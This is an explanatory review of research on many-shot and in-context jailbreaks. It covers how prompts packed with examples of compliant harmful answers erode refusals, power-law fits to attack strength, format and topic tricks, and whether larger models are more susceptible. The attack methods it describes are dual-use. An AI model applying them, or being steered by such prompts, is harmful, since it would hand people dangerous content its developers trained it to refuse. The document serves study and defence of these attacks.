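# Many-shot and in-context jailbreaks: do they grow more effective as models become more capable?

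## What is an in-context jailbreak, and what can grow with capability?

In an in-context jailbreak, an attacker fills a large language model's prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful requests, then adds a harmful request of their own. The model tends to continue the pattern, so it may answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers call the attack a many-shot jailbreak when it uses dozens or hundreds of examples. Anthropic reported in *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) that the attack is often more effective on larger models, and called this particularly concerning because larger models are also potentially the most harmful.

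### Learning from a prompt

A language model reads text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and predicts which token comes next. Its parameters are the numbers that determine those predictions. Training adjusts them, and model size is usually measured by how many there are. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take in at once.

In-context learning is when a model picks up a task or behaviour from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights (also called parameters). For example, if a prompt lists five English words, each followed by its French translation, and ends with a sixth English word, a capable model will supply the French, even though the prompt contains no instruction to translate. Each worked example is called a "shot".

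In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) studied this ability in GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. Its context window of 2,048 tokens could hold roughly 10 to 100 examples. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. They also trained smaller versions, down to 125 million parameters, and found that examples often raised scores more in larger models. They left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from training. The examples in a jailbreak might likewise teach harmful behaviour or just bring out behaviour that the model already had.

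Jailbreaks can bring out harmful behaviour because the text models are trained on inevitably includes harmful information, as *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out. Developers therefore add safety training before release. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on conversations in which the assistant responds as they want. In reinforcement learning, they score the model's own answers and adjust the model to give more answers like the high-scoring ones. Both methods teach the model to refuse harmful requests, usually with a short statement that it can't help.

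A jailbreak is an input that gets around this training. Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023), in *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, trace the idea to operating systems, where an exploit gives a user privileges that they shouldn't have. Their definition is broad enough to include getting a Spanish translation tool to produce Hindi. Safety research mostly concerns the narrower case of getting content that the model should refuse to produce. Its standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts (or of harmful requests) on which an attack obtains such content.

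### The few-shot attack and its mirror image

Rao and colleagues listed "few-shot hacking" among the known techniques in May 2023, illustrating it with an attacker who misleads a sentiment classifier using wrongly labelled examples. Later that year, *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to refusals. In its In-Context Attack, the attacker places a handful of harmful requests, each with a compliant answer, before the real request. The examples can be on a different subject from that request. In its In-Context Defense, the developer instead places harmful requests with refusals at the start of the conversation, before the user's text.

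Wei and colleagues tried the attack on GPT-4 and on three open models with about 7 billion parameters each (Vicuna, Llama-2 and QWen). On AdvBench, a collection of about 500 harmful requests, the success rate against Vicuna rose from 1% with no examples to 8% with one, 45% with five and 87% with ten. On HarmBench, another benchmark, ten examples raised the success rate against Vicuna from 19% to 60%, about half the rise on AdvBench. The researchers had taken their demonstration requests from AdvBench and generated the harmful answers with Vicuna, which may have made the attack more effective for that combination of model and benchmark.

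Examples of refusals in the prompt can also make a model more likely to refuse. Wei and colleagues tested this defence against an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to the request. The attack succeeded 60% of the time against an undefended Vicuna, 12% with one refusal example and 4% with two. Against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewording the request, two refusal examples lowered the success rate only from 59% to 48% on Vicuna, but from 20% to 2% on GPT-4. When Vicuna's prompt contained both attack examples and refusal examples, two refusals cut the success rate of a one-example attack from 8% to 1%, but that of a ten-example attack only from 87% to 56%.

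To explain why so few examples suffice, Wei and colleagues offer a simple model. They treat the language model's output distribution P as a mixture of a harmful distribution and a safe one:

P = λP_H + (1 − λ)P_S

Safety training makes λ, the weight on the harmful part, small but probably never zero. Each compliant example is much likelier under P_H than under P_S, so each one shifts the odds towards the harmful part. If Δ is the least by which one example shifts the logarithm of those odds, then the number of examples k that brings the model within ε of the harmful part's own level of risk is at most about

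k = (1/Δ) × (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε))

Because the number of examples needed depends on the logarithm of λ, an attacker can offset a large reduction in λ with few extra examples. If safety training makes λ a thousand times smaller, the attacker needs only 6.9/Δ more examples, since ln 1000 is about 6.9. That is about seven if Δ is 1. For refusal examples, the corresponding term is ln(1/(1 − λ)), which is close to zero in a safety-trained model, so one or two refusals may be enough. This fits the experiments, but the derivation assumes that examples change only the balance between P_H and P_S, and this may well not hold in real models.

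In 2023 the context window limited how many examples an attacker could include. The three open models had windows of 4,096 tokens, which held fifteen of Wei and colleagues' examples, or ten for Llama-2 because of its long built-in instructions. In February 2024 Pichai and Hassabis's *Our next-generation model* announced Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with a standard window of 128,000 tokens, a limited preview with 1 million and successful research tests with 10 million. The last figure described an experiment, not a product, though it often appears as the upper end of the range. One million has since become an ordinary commercial size, and Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* page lists it for that 2026 model. A window of that size would hold more than 3,500 examples of the length Wei and colleagues used. Anil, Durmus and colleagues extended the attack from a handful of examples to hundreds in *Many-shot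 Jailbreaking*, the technical paper behind Anthropic's announcement.

### Seven things that "scale" can mean

The claim that in-context jailbreaks "get worse with scale" can refer to at least seven quantities. The attacker controls some of them, and the developer controls others.

| Quantity | What it measures | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of shots | Worked examples in the prompt | Attacker, up to what fits |
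| Context length | Tokens in the prompt, whatever their content | Attacker, within the developer's limit |
| Model size | Number of parameters | Developer |
| Measured capability | Scores on general benchmarks | Developer, through size, data and training |
| Safety training | Amount and kind of training to refuse | Developer |
| Attacker's effort | Attempts, computing power, skill, access to the model's internals | Attacker, though the developer can restrict access |
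| Reasoning before the answer | Text that the model generates for itself before replying | Developer, sometimes the customer |

Several of these change together unless an experimenter varies them separately. Each extra shot also makes the prompt longer, so a rising success rate could come from the examples or from the length. Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, attribute most of the effect to length, which is reason enough to treat the two as separate variables.

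Capability also depends on more than size. Pichai and Hassabis described Gemini 1.5 Pro as a mid-size model that performed at about the level of 1.0 Ultra, Google's largest model at the time. A trend across model sizes within one family therefore may not hold across successive generations, where better data and training methods can raise capability without adding parameters.

Wei and colleagues' results for GPT-4 show why comparisons between unrelated models are hard to interpret. With five examples on AdvBench, the attack succeeded 1% of the time against GPT-4 and 43% against QWen. With fifteen examples, it succeeded 79% of the time against GPT-4 and 55% against QWen. The more capable model therefore looks far safer at five examples but less safe at fifteen. The comparison can't explain either result, because the models differed in capability, safety training and context window, and presumably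 in size.

The measured success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. An attack that works on 1% of independent attempts has about a 63% chance of working at least once in a hundred. A model can therefore look robust when success is measured per attempt and weak when the attacker gets many tries. Methods also differ in what each attempt requires. Wei and colleagues note that their attack runs the model once per request, while attacks that optimise a string of characters need hundreds of runs, and some also need access to the model's internals.

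Reasoning before the answer is the newest of the seven. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Opus 5 reasons by default, but customers can turn this off except at the highest effort settings. If reasoning does protect a model, an attacker who is a customer could sometimes remove that protection.

### Compliance, likelihood and usefulness

Studies also differ in the outcomes they measure. The most common is compliance, meaning whether the model gives a forbidden answer at all, and even this takes judgement to measure. A simple method searches the response for stock phrases of refusal and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Wei and colleagues thought this unreliable, so on AdvBench they added a second model as a judge and had people settle the cases where the two methods disagreed.

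A harmful answer can become much more likely long before a model starts to comply at a noticeable rate. If a few added examples raise its probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a researcher who samples a hundred responses before and after will almost certainly see only refusals and record a success rate of zero both times. Anil and colleagues therefore rely on the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the harmful answer. In this example it falls from 13.8 to 9.2. But it measures only the probability of particular harmful answers that the researchers wrote or generated beforehand, and a model might comply in different words. It also requires access to the model's token probabilities, which not every developer provides.

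Jailbroken answers also differ in how useful they are to the attacker. Rao and colleagues distinguish attacks that only make a model depart from its intended behaviour from attacks that also achieve the attacker's goal. Yi and colleagues observe that methods which force a model to choose improbable tokens can produce incoherent or irrelevant text. Usefulness may be the most important outcome for claims about capability, because two models with the same success rate pose different risks if one gives a vague answer and the other a correct and detailed one. The more capable model will usually give the better answer.

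### Why size could cut either way

A model that learns more from examples should also learn more from bad examples. The most direct early evidence comes from classification tasks rather than harmful requests. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models examples with deliberately wrong labels, such as positive film reviews labelled "negative" and vice versa. A model that ignores the examples and goes by the ordinary meaning of the words will still answer correctly, while one that follows them will score below 50% on a two-way choice.

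Small models mostly ignored the wrong labels. With every label flipped, by contrast, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the InstructGPT family, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, which means that it had largely adopted the inverted rule. Parameter count alone doesn't account for the difference: GPT-3, at 175 billion parameters, dropped to guessing but never went below it. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) is a more recent test on small models, with a similar result. About 52% of predictions on two sentiment datasets matched the inverted labels, roughly what coin-flipping would give. (The paper also reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but that number carries no information, because on a two-way choice no prediction can match both the true label and its opposite.)

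Jerry Wei and colleagues also found that instruction tuning, which is further training to follow instructions, can have the opposite effect. They compared PaLM, a Google model in three sizes, with Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version. With every label flipped, PaLM's accuracy went as low as 31%, while no Flan-PaLM model scored below chance. Flan-PaLM also learned better when the labels were meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar". The extra training had improved learning from examples, but it had increased reliance on prior knowledge even more. This is only an analogy for jailbreaks, because instruction tuning is not safety training and a mislabelled film review is very different from a dangerous request. But it suggests that training can make a model hold to what it already knows even as it gets better at learning from its prompt.

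Refusal could similarly improve with capability. A more capable model may generalise better from its safety training and may recognise disguised requests that a weaker model would miss. Yi and colleagues expect that, as models' language skills improve, they might more easily detect attacks that hide a request in an uncommon language. A strong in-context learner should also respond well to a developer's refusal examples.

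In the In-Context Attack formula, greater capability might raise Δ, the effect of each harmful example, while better safety training lowers λ, the initial chance of harm. Because λ enters only through its logarithm and Δ divides the whole expression, a modest gain in learning from examples could offset a very large reduction in λ. If Δ doubled, for instance, λ could fall to roughly its own square before the attacker needed any extra examples.

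## How does the attack grow stronger as examples are added?

The most detailed measurements of how the attack grows stronger as examples are added are still those in Anil and colleagues' NeurIPS 2024 paper. Its percentages are for Claude 2.0 and other models of that time, which developers have since replaced.

### The experiments on Claude 2.0 and its contemporaries

Anil and colleagues tested the attack in three settings. The first used malicious requests in four categories: violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. The second used yes/no questions about traits such as psychopathy and narcissism, where the unwanted behaviour was to answer as a person with that trait would. In the third, users asked ordinary questions about topics such as opera or cooking, and the unwanted behaviour was to insult them.

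A model that had not been trained to refuse wrote the malicious requests and the harmful answers. Claude 2.0 itself judged whether each reply was harmful, and its judgments matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 replies. The researchers used the same final requests at every prompt length, so longer prompts differed from shorter ones only in having more examples. The table shows the share of malicious requests that Claude 2.0 answered.

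| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 32 | 4% | 18% | 8% | 12% |
| 64 | 14% | 37% | 33% | 31% |
| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

In Anil and colleagues' tests on Claude 2.0, the attack needed far fewer examples to produce insults than to succeed on malicious requests. The model insulted users more than half the time after about 8 shots, and more than 90% of the time after 256. Malicious requests failed almost completely at 5 shots, and even at 205 the attack succeeded on only 39% of the violent or hateful ones. Anil and colleagues therefore simplify slightly when they state that the attack doesn't work at all with 5 shots and works consistently with 256.

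They also report no plateau in the malicious category with prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens. They gave no error bars because they considered the same trend across many datasets more valuable than one precise measurement. The exact percentages are all multiples of 1/256, which suggests that each is based on 256 requests and has a margin of error of up to about six percentage points. The rise in the discrimination category from 64% to 68% could therefore be chance. The other three categories rose by at least ten points over the same interval.

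Anil and colleagues used only the personality questions to compare models from different developers. They tested Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) and Mistral 7B, a small open model. About 128 shots were enough to make all five give the psychopathic answer almost every time. This is good evidence that the effect isn't specific to one company's training, but weaker evidence about dangerous requests, because a model can answer a yes/no question by choosing between two words, and the answer is of no practical use to an attacker.

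### Measuring the change before the model complies

With one to four examples, Claude 2.0 answered fewer than 1% of the malicious requests in every category, and the success rate showed no upward trend. To detect changes at such low rates, Anil and colleagues use the negative log-likelihood, which they define as

NLL = E[−ln P(a\* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q\*)]

Here q₁, a₁ and so on are the n example questions and their harmful answers, q\* is the final request, and a\* is a harmful answer to it that the researchers already have. P is the probability that the model assigns to a\* given all the text before it. E is the average over many choices of examples and final requests.

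This quantity also takes little compute to measure. A language model assigns a probability to every token it reads, so one pass over a prompt with 100 question-answer pairs gives a measurement for the first answer (with no examples before it), the second (with one), and so on up to the hundredth. But the points on the resulting curve share most of their data, so a smooth curve is weaker evidence of a consistent trend than if each point came from a separate experiment.

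### The power law

In all three settings, Anil and colleagues found that the negative log-likelihood falls with the number of shots according to

NLL(n) = C n^(−a) + K

- n is the number of shots.
- C sets the height of the curve. With one shot, the negative log-likelihood is C + K, so a larger C means that the harmful answer starts out less likely. Researchers usually call this parameter the intercept.
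- a is the exponent, which determines how fast the negative log-likelihood falls as the attacker adds shots.
- K is the level that the curve approaches as n grows without limit. If K is zero, the probability of the harmful answer approaches 1. If K is 2, it can never exceed e^(−2), or about 0.14.

When K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives ln NLL = ln C − a ln n, which is a straight line with slope −a on logarithmic axes. The measured curves for all five models became straight once the prompts contained enough shots.

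The table uses invented numbers to show how the two main parameters differ. It gives the probability of a single harmful answer, converted from the negative log-likelihood with K set to zero.

| Shots | C = 8, a = 0.6 | C = 16, a = 0.6 | C = 8, a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0000001 | 0.0003 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 32 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 256 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.22 |

In the first column, the answer goes from about one chance in 3,000 with a single shot to three chances in four with 256.

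The number of shots that brings the negative log-likelihood down to some level L follows from rearranging the law:

n = (C/L)^(1/a)

Doubling C therefore multiplies the number of shots needed by 2^(1/a), which is about 3.2 when a is 0.6. In the invented example, the attacker needs 32 shots to reach a probability of 0.37 when C is 8, and about 102 when C is 16. Halving the exponent has a much larger effect because it squares the number of shots needed, from 32 to 1,024 when C is 8.

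Anil and colleagues report the intercept and the exponent separately because a defence that raises only the intercept delays the attack, and an attacker with enough room in the context window can overcome it by adding more examples. They found that ordinary safety training mainly changed the intercept, and that larger models tended to have larger exponents.

### Repeating the result

A separate group within the same team repeated the attack with its own code on 200 requests from HarmBench, the public benchmark that Wei and colleagues had also used. With 128 shots, the attack succeeded against Claude 2.0 on 31% of the requests. HarmBench's creators had earlier tried several other attacks on that model. The best, PAIR, succeeded 2% of the time, and jailbreaks written by people never succeeded.

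The two figures come from different judges because the team used GPT-4 instead of HarmBench's own classifier. This probably doesn't inflate the many-shot attack's success rate, since when the two disagreed, GPT-4 was usually the one that judged the reply harmless. The 31% is also near the bottom of the 29% to 64% range that the team found on its own requests at 128 shots. Some of the gap may come from the examples, because the categories with the lowest success rates also had the fewest requests in HarmBench and so contributed the fewest examples to the prompts.

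*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) found the power law in a different model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Anyone can download this model, whereas most of the original experiments used models and data that Anthropic keeps private. The replication isn't fully independent, because Panickssery also worked on the original paper and one of the four datasets came from it. The researchers used prompts of up to 48 shots, about as many as they could fit in the model's 8,192-token window, and tested 100 final requests at each length.

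They also had two larger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, judge Llama's replies to the longest prompts. The judges rated between 21% and 46% of the replies inappropriate on three datasets of harmful requests, and 96% or 97% on the insults dataset. With only four examples, the rate was already 42% for insults but at most 7% for the harmful requests. As with Claude 2.0, a few examples were enough to make the model insulting, while getting it to answer dangerous requests took many more.

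### Format and topic

The attack's strength depends on the prompt's format as well as the number of shots. Anil and colleagues tested this on the insults dataset by changing the labels that mark who is speaking in the prompt. The change shifted the intercept substantially but left the slope almost the same. The unfamiliar labels seemed to make the attack more effective, possibly because safety training had used only the standard ones.

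They also looked at Claude 2.0's internal activations while it read ordinary conversations in which unrelated words replaced the usual speaker labels. Over the first few turns, the model's representations of the new labels came to resemble those of the original labels. This may explain why the format affects where the curve starts more than how fast it falls, since the model soon infers from context which speaker is the assistant.

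Ackerman and Panickssery got a different result on Llama 3.1 8B. Unfamiliar labels flattened the slope on all three datasets of harmful requests, though not on the insults. With these labels, the judges found 99% or 100% of the replies to harmful requests appropriate at the longest prompts. The researchers suspect this is partly because a small model may not recognise the unfamiliar labels as a conversation at all. If so, changing the format would protect a more capable model less, which would reconcile the two results. Neither paper tests this directly.

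The topic of the examples also matters. An attacker seeking dangerous information may have no examples of the answers they want, so Anil and colleagues tried examples on other subjects. When the final requests were in the deception category, examples drawn only from the discrimination category had no effect, but examples drawn from every category except deception worked about as well as deception examples. In most other categories, the mismatch weakened the attack, but its success still rose steadily with the number of shots.

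One plausible reason is that examples on a single subject are consistent with an assistant that answers questions about that subject but may refuse others, while varied examples are consistent only with an assistant that answers everything. Examples related to the final request seem to help most when there are few examples. In the HarmBench tests, taking examples from the same category as the final request raised the success rate, especially in the shorter prompts.

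*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) studies multimodal models, which can take in images as well as text, and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the attack's success rate. The inputs include the number of harmful examples, their share of all the examples and their variety, measured by the number of different harmful categories. The researchers fitted the curve to part of their data, and it accurately predicted the success rate for combinations they had held back.

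### Harmless tasks follow the same kind of law

Anil and colleagues suspected that the attack uses the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning, so they measured how well a model learned six harmless tasks from examples. The tasks included TriviaQA, on which Brown and colleagues had tested GPT-3, and tests of logic and common sense. They used the base model of Anthropic's Claude 2.0, before fine-tuning. On all six tasks, the negative log-likelihood of the target answer again fell roughly as a power of the number of examples.

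The match is suggestive but can't settle the question, because many unrelated processes produce power laws, and the team's attempts to derive one from a model's workings rely on a much-simplified picture. The team also cites earlier work showing that a language model's average prediction error on ordinary text falls as a power of the number of preceding tokens, even without worked examples. Some of the shared pattern could therefore come from the length of the prompt.

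Still, the comparison is evidence against treating the attack as a flaw specific to safety training. If a model uses the same internal machinery to learn trivia and harmful behaviour from examples, a developer will find it hard to disable the harmful learning without damaging the harmless kind.

### Limits of the law

Each probability in the invented table is for one particular answer. This hardly matters for a yes/no question, which has only two possible answers, but it matters a great deal when the answer is free text. On the malicious requests, the negative log-likelihoods for Claude 2.0 were roughly between 400 and 560. Even 400 corresponds to a probability of about 10^(−174), yet at 64 shots the model answered between 14% and 37% of such requests. Both figures can be correct because the attack succeeds if the model gives a harmful answer in any wording.

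The negative log-likelihood of a long answer is in effect the sum of two terms:

−ln P(answer) = −ln P(model complies) − ln P(this wording, given that it complies)

Added examples can lower both terms. In most of the experiments the target answers came from the same source as the examples, so part of the measured fall may come from the model picking up their style rather than becoming readier to comply. The success rates don't have this problem, and they also rise with the number of examples. But they don't establish that readiness to comply follows a power law with the published exponent.

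Averaging logarithms also gives a different result from averaging probabilities. If a model gives one harmful answer a probability of 0.9 and another a probability of 0.0001, the average probability is about 0.45. The average negative log-likelihood is about 4.7, which corresponds to a probability of just under 0.01. A few requests for which a harmful answer remains very unlikely can therefore keep the average negative log-likelihood high even when the attack succeeds on many others.

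Another limit is that the original measurements stop at a few hundred shots and the Llama replication at 48, while a million-token context window can hold thousands. Predictions for prompts that long depend heavily on K, which is hard to estimate from shorter ones. In the invented example, raising K from 0 to 0.1 lowers the probability at 32 shots only from 0.37 to 0.33, but it also caps the probability at 0.90, however many shots the attacker adds.

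Other formulas fit the data as well. The plain law breaks down at zero shots, where n^(−a) becomes infinite, so Anil and colleagues also tried a bounded version:

NLL(n) = C(1 + n/n_c)^(−a) + K

The added parameter n_c marks roughly where the curve bends from nearly flat into a power law. With it, the formula fit the psychopathy results accurately even for small n, in an older family of models. The researchers concede that it may fit well only because of the extra parameter. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derives a different formula by assuming that a model updates its estimate of the task with each example. In tests on GPT-2 models, this formula was as accurate as existing scaling laws. It also predicted when many examples would bring back behaviour that training had suppressed. A good fit within the tested range therefore doesn't establish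 that the curve is a power law, and formulas that agree within that range may diverge beyond it.

### A separate law for repeated attempts

In Best-of-N jailbreaking, introduced by Hughes and colleagues in 2024, an attacker keeps trying randomly changed versions of a refused request. Researchers have reported that success follows a power law in the number of attempts, N, which is easily confused with the power law in the number of shots. According to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), Hughes and colleagues stopped sampling a request once an attempt had succeeded, or after 10,000 attempts, so the attempts weren't strictly independent.

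Biroli (September 2026) disputed the law itself in *Escaping Alignment*. In experiments on five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the exponent drifted as N increased. Biroli's explanation is that some requests are harder to jailbreak than others. The easy ones succeed early, so the hard ones make up a growing share of the remaining failures. If difficulty varies across requests as Biroli's model assumes, the slope of the curve changes slowly, and the curve can look like a straight line over a limited range.

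This criticism doesn't apply directly to many-shot jailbreaking, because adding shots changes the odds that an attack succeeds, whereas repeating an attack gives more chances at roughly the same odds. But the many-shot law is also based on lines that look straight over a limited range, and on averages over requests of very different difficulty.

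## Are larger models easier to jailbreak with many examples?

The claim that larger models are easier to jailbreak with many examples comes mainly from one comparison within Anthropic's Claude 2.0 family. Anil and colleagues attacked models of five sizes, all fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, and fitted a power law to each. Larger models tended to need fewer shots to reach a given probability of a harmful answer. They also had larger exponents, so the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer fell faster as the number of shots grew. Anil and colleagues expect the attack to work better on larger models unless developers find a fix that leaves other capabilities intact.

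### What the Claude 2.0 comparison measured

Anil and colleagues hedge this claim. In the introduction to the first version of their paper, from April 2024, they wrote that the attack "tends to be more effective" on larger models. The NeurIPS version has "often" instead. Anthropic also used "often" in its announcement, and tentatively attributed the pattern to larger models tending to be better at in-context learning, "at least on some tasks".

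The published plot labels the models from "tiny" to "huge" without giving parameter counts, so outside readers can't tell whether the largest was ten or a thousand times the size of the smallest. It doesn't name the dataset either, but the answers were probably the yes/no answers to the personality questions. The plotted values run from roughly 0.1 to 1, which corresponds to probabilities between about 0.90 and 0.37 for the harmful answer. On the free-text datasets, the values for Claude 2.0 were around 100 or more for insults and above 400 for malicious requests, so the answers in the size comparison must be very short.

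Yes/no answers avoid the problem of wording, but they are weak evidence of how models respond to dangerous requests. Anil and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the same comparison on the insults dataset, but the appendix shows results for the psychopathy questions instead. They give no figures for malicious requests when they discuss model size.

Comparing models within one family is still better than comparing models from different developers, because the training data and methods are presumably similar. But it can't show whether the pattern holds for other families, and it leaves open how safety training interacts with size. The same training might make a large model much less likely than a small one to give a harmful answer when the prompt contains no examples.

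### How a short test can rank models in the wrong order

A model with a larger exponent can still be safer at some prompt lengths, because the intercept matters too. In an invented example, a small model has an intercept C of 8 and an exponent a of 0.4, while a large model has an intercept of 16 and an exponent of 0.8. K is zero for both. The table gives the probability of a single harmful answer.

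| Shots | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0000001 |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 16 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 64 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| 256 | 0.42 | 0.83 |

With one shot, the large model is about 3,000 times less likely to give the harmful answer. With 64, it is two and a half times more likely to. The two curves cross where

n = (C_large / C_small)^(1/(a_large − a_small))

which here is 2^2.5, or just under 6 shots. A developer who tested both models with up to four shots would conclude that the large one was safer. The test would also give little warning of what was coming, because at the crossing point both models give the harmful answer only about 2% of the time.

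More safety training could make the short test even more misleading. If it doubled the large model's intercept to 32 without changing the exponent, the two models' curves would cross at 32 shots instead of about 6. The large model would then look safer in a test with two dozen examples, but at 256 shots it would still give the harmful answer with probability 0.68, compared with 0.42 for the small model.

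Where the curves cross depends heavily on the gap between the exponents. If the large model's exponent were 0.5 instead of 0.8, with its intercept at 16, the curves would not cross until 1,024 shots, well beyond the lengths that Anil and colleagues tested. When they discuss size, they mention exponents but not intercepts, so their discussion doesn't establish whether or where the Claude 2.0 models' curves cross. Since the larger models tended to need fewer shots, any crossing is probably at the short end of the range.

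### A single law for size and shots

In an appendix, Anil and colleagues propose a formula that predicts in-context learning from model size and the number of shots together. They call it a double-scaling law:

NLL(n, N) = Cₙ(1 + n/n_c)^(−αₙ) + C_N(1 + N/N_c)^(−α_N)

Here n is the number of shots and N is the number of model parameters. The other six symbols are constants fit to the data. The first term is the bounded power law in the number of shots. The second term, which falls as the model grows, replaces K, the level the curve approaches as shots accumulate.

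Because N doesn't appear in the first term, an added shot lowers the negative log-likelihood by the same amount in every model. But a larger model needs fewer shots to reach a given level because its whole curve is lower. In an invented example, the first term is 8(1 + n)^(−0.6) for both models, and the second is 1.0 for a small model and 0.5 for a large one. The small model needs about 101 shots to reach a negative log-likelihood of 1.5, while the large model needs 31. The small model can't reach 1.0 with any number of shots, while the large model reaches it at about 101.

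Under this law the two curves never cross, so a short test would rank the models correctly. This seems to conflict with the Claude 2.0 comparison, in which the exponent grew with model size. Some of the disagreement could come from how researchers fit the curves. Both models in the example have an exponent of 0.6. But if a researcher set K to zero and drew a straight line on logarithmic axes between the points at 7 and 63 shots, the exponent would appear to be 0.31 for the small model and 0.40 for the large one, so the large model would wrongly seem to learn faster. This happens because K makes up more of the small model's total, so the same absolute fall is a smaller percentage of it. Whether a similar error affected the Claude 2.0 exponents depends on how the researchers handled K.

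The evidence for the double-scaling law comes from an older line of Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The law fit well on TruthfulQA, which has questions that invite common misconceptions, and on GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems. But the researchers tested only four model sizes, and three of the law's six constants describe the effect of size. A curve with three adjustable constants can match almost any smooth progression through four points, so the good fit is weak evidence about sizes they didn't test.

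The law also failed on the psychopathy questions, the only one of the three datasets that involves unwanted behaviour. This fits the main result, at least if the Claude 2.0 plot does show personality questions, because on such questions model size seems to change more than just the level the curve approaches. For harmful requests with free-text answers, the paper's evidence doesn't show which description is better.

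The paper's theory also doesn't explain why the exponent should depend on size. Its toy model has a single attention head, a component that carries information from earlier text to the current token. The head averages one signal from each shot. As the number of shots n grows, the average settles towards a fixed value, with a random error that shrinks as 1/√n. Across many prompts, errors in opposite directions cancel to a first approximation, so the gap between the expected success rate and its limit shrinks as 1/n. This gives an exponent of 1 for models of any size. The April 2024 version left out the cancellation and gave an exponent of 1/2 for varied examples. If larger models do have larger exponents, the cause is something the toy model omits.

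### Success rates in seven multimodal models

Researchers can also look for a crossing directly by attacking models of several sizes with more and more examples and counting the successes. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, from September 2026, has such data for seven models that accept images as well as text. Four are from Alibaba's open Qwen3-VL family. The others are Kimi-VL, which is also open, and two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

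The researchers drew their requests from SafetyBench, whose 13 prohibited categories range from malware and hate speech to unauthorised legal advice. They placed up to 12 harmful examples before each request and tested three versions of the attack, which altered the images, the text or both to make it stronger. They used GPT-5 to judge the replies. The table shows the image version's average success rate over five runs.

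| Model | No examples | 4 | 8 | 12 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 38% | 55% | 68% | 73% | 35 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 31% | 51% | 64% | 71% | 39 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 26% | 49% | 58% | 65% | 39 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 23% | 46% | 52% | 63% | 41 |
| Kimi-VL 16B | 24% | 44% | 51% | 63% | 39 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16% | 34% | 44% | 52% | 36 |

Without examples, the attack succeeded less often on each larger Qwen model. Adding examples raised the success rate in every model, and the rise tended to be somewhat greater in the larger Qwen models. In the image version, the rate rose by 35 points in the smallest model and 41 in the largest, compared with 35 and 39 in the text version and 31 and 37 in the combined version. The rise didn't grow steadily with size, and in the text and combined versions it was smallest in the 4B model. Results typically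 varied by one to three points between runs, so small differences between neighbouring sizes could be chance.

At every number of examples, in all three versions, the smallest of the four Qwen models was the easiest to jailbreak and the largest was the hardest. The gap between them didn't close steadily. In the image version, it was 15 points with no examples, 9 with four, 16 with eight and 9 with twelve. These results are not a sound basis for predicting whether the largest model would become easier to jailbreak than the smallest in a longer prompt.

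Steepness can also be measured by the factor by which examples multiply the odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures. This is the natural measure under the study's theory, which follows Wei and colleagues in treating a model as a mixture of a harmful and a safe mode. In that theory, each harmful example adds a roughly fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the harmful mode. In the image version, twelve examples multiplied the odds of success by 4.3 for the smallest Qwen model and 5.9 for the largest, which again suggests a stronger response in the larger model. For GPT-5.4, the choice of measure changes the conclusion. In the text version, its success rate rose 36 points, from 11% to 47%, compared with 40 points for the 8B Qwen model, but its odds rose more than sevenfold, the largest proportional increase of any model in that version.

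Several features of the design limit what these figures can show about size:

- The researchers altered the final request as well as the examples. The column with no examples therefore measures resistance to another kind of attack, and the models started at success rates of 16% to 38%, whereas Claude 2.0 had started near zero.
- They couldn't optimise the alterations directly on GPT-5.4 or Gemini, so they used ones developed on an older open model, MiniGPT-4. The lower success rates for the commercial models may partly reflect a weaker attack.
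- The "30B" Qwen model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, fewer than the 4B and 8B models use. It is the largest by one count and not by the other.
- Twelve examples is far short of the hundreds in a many-shot attack.

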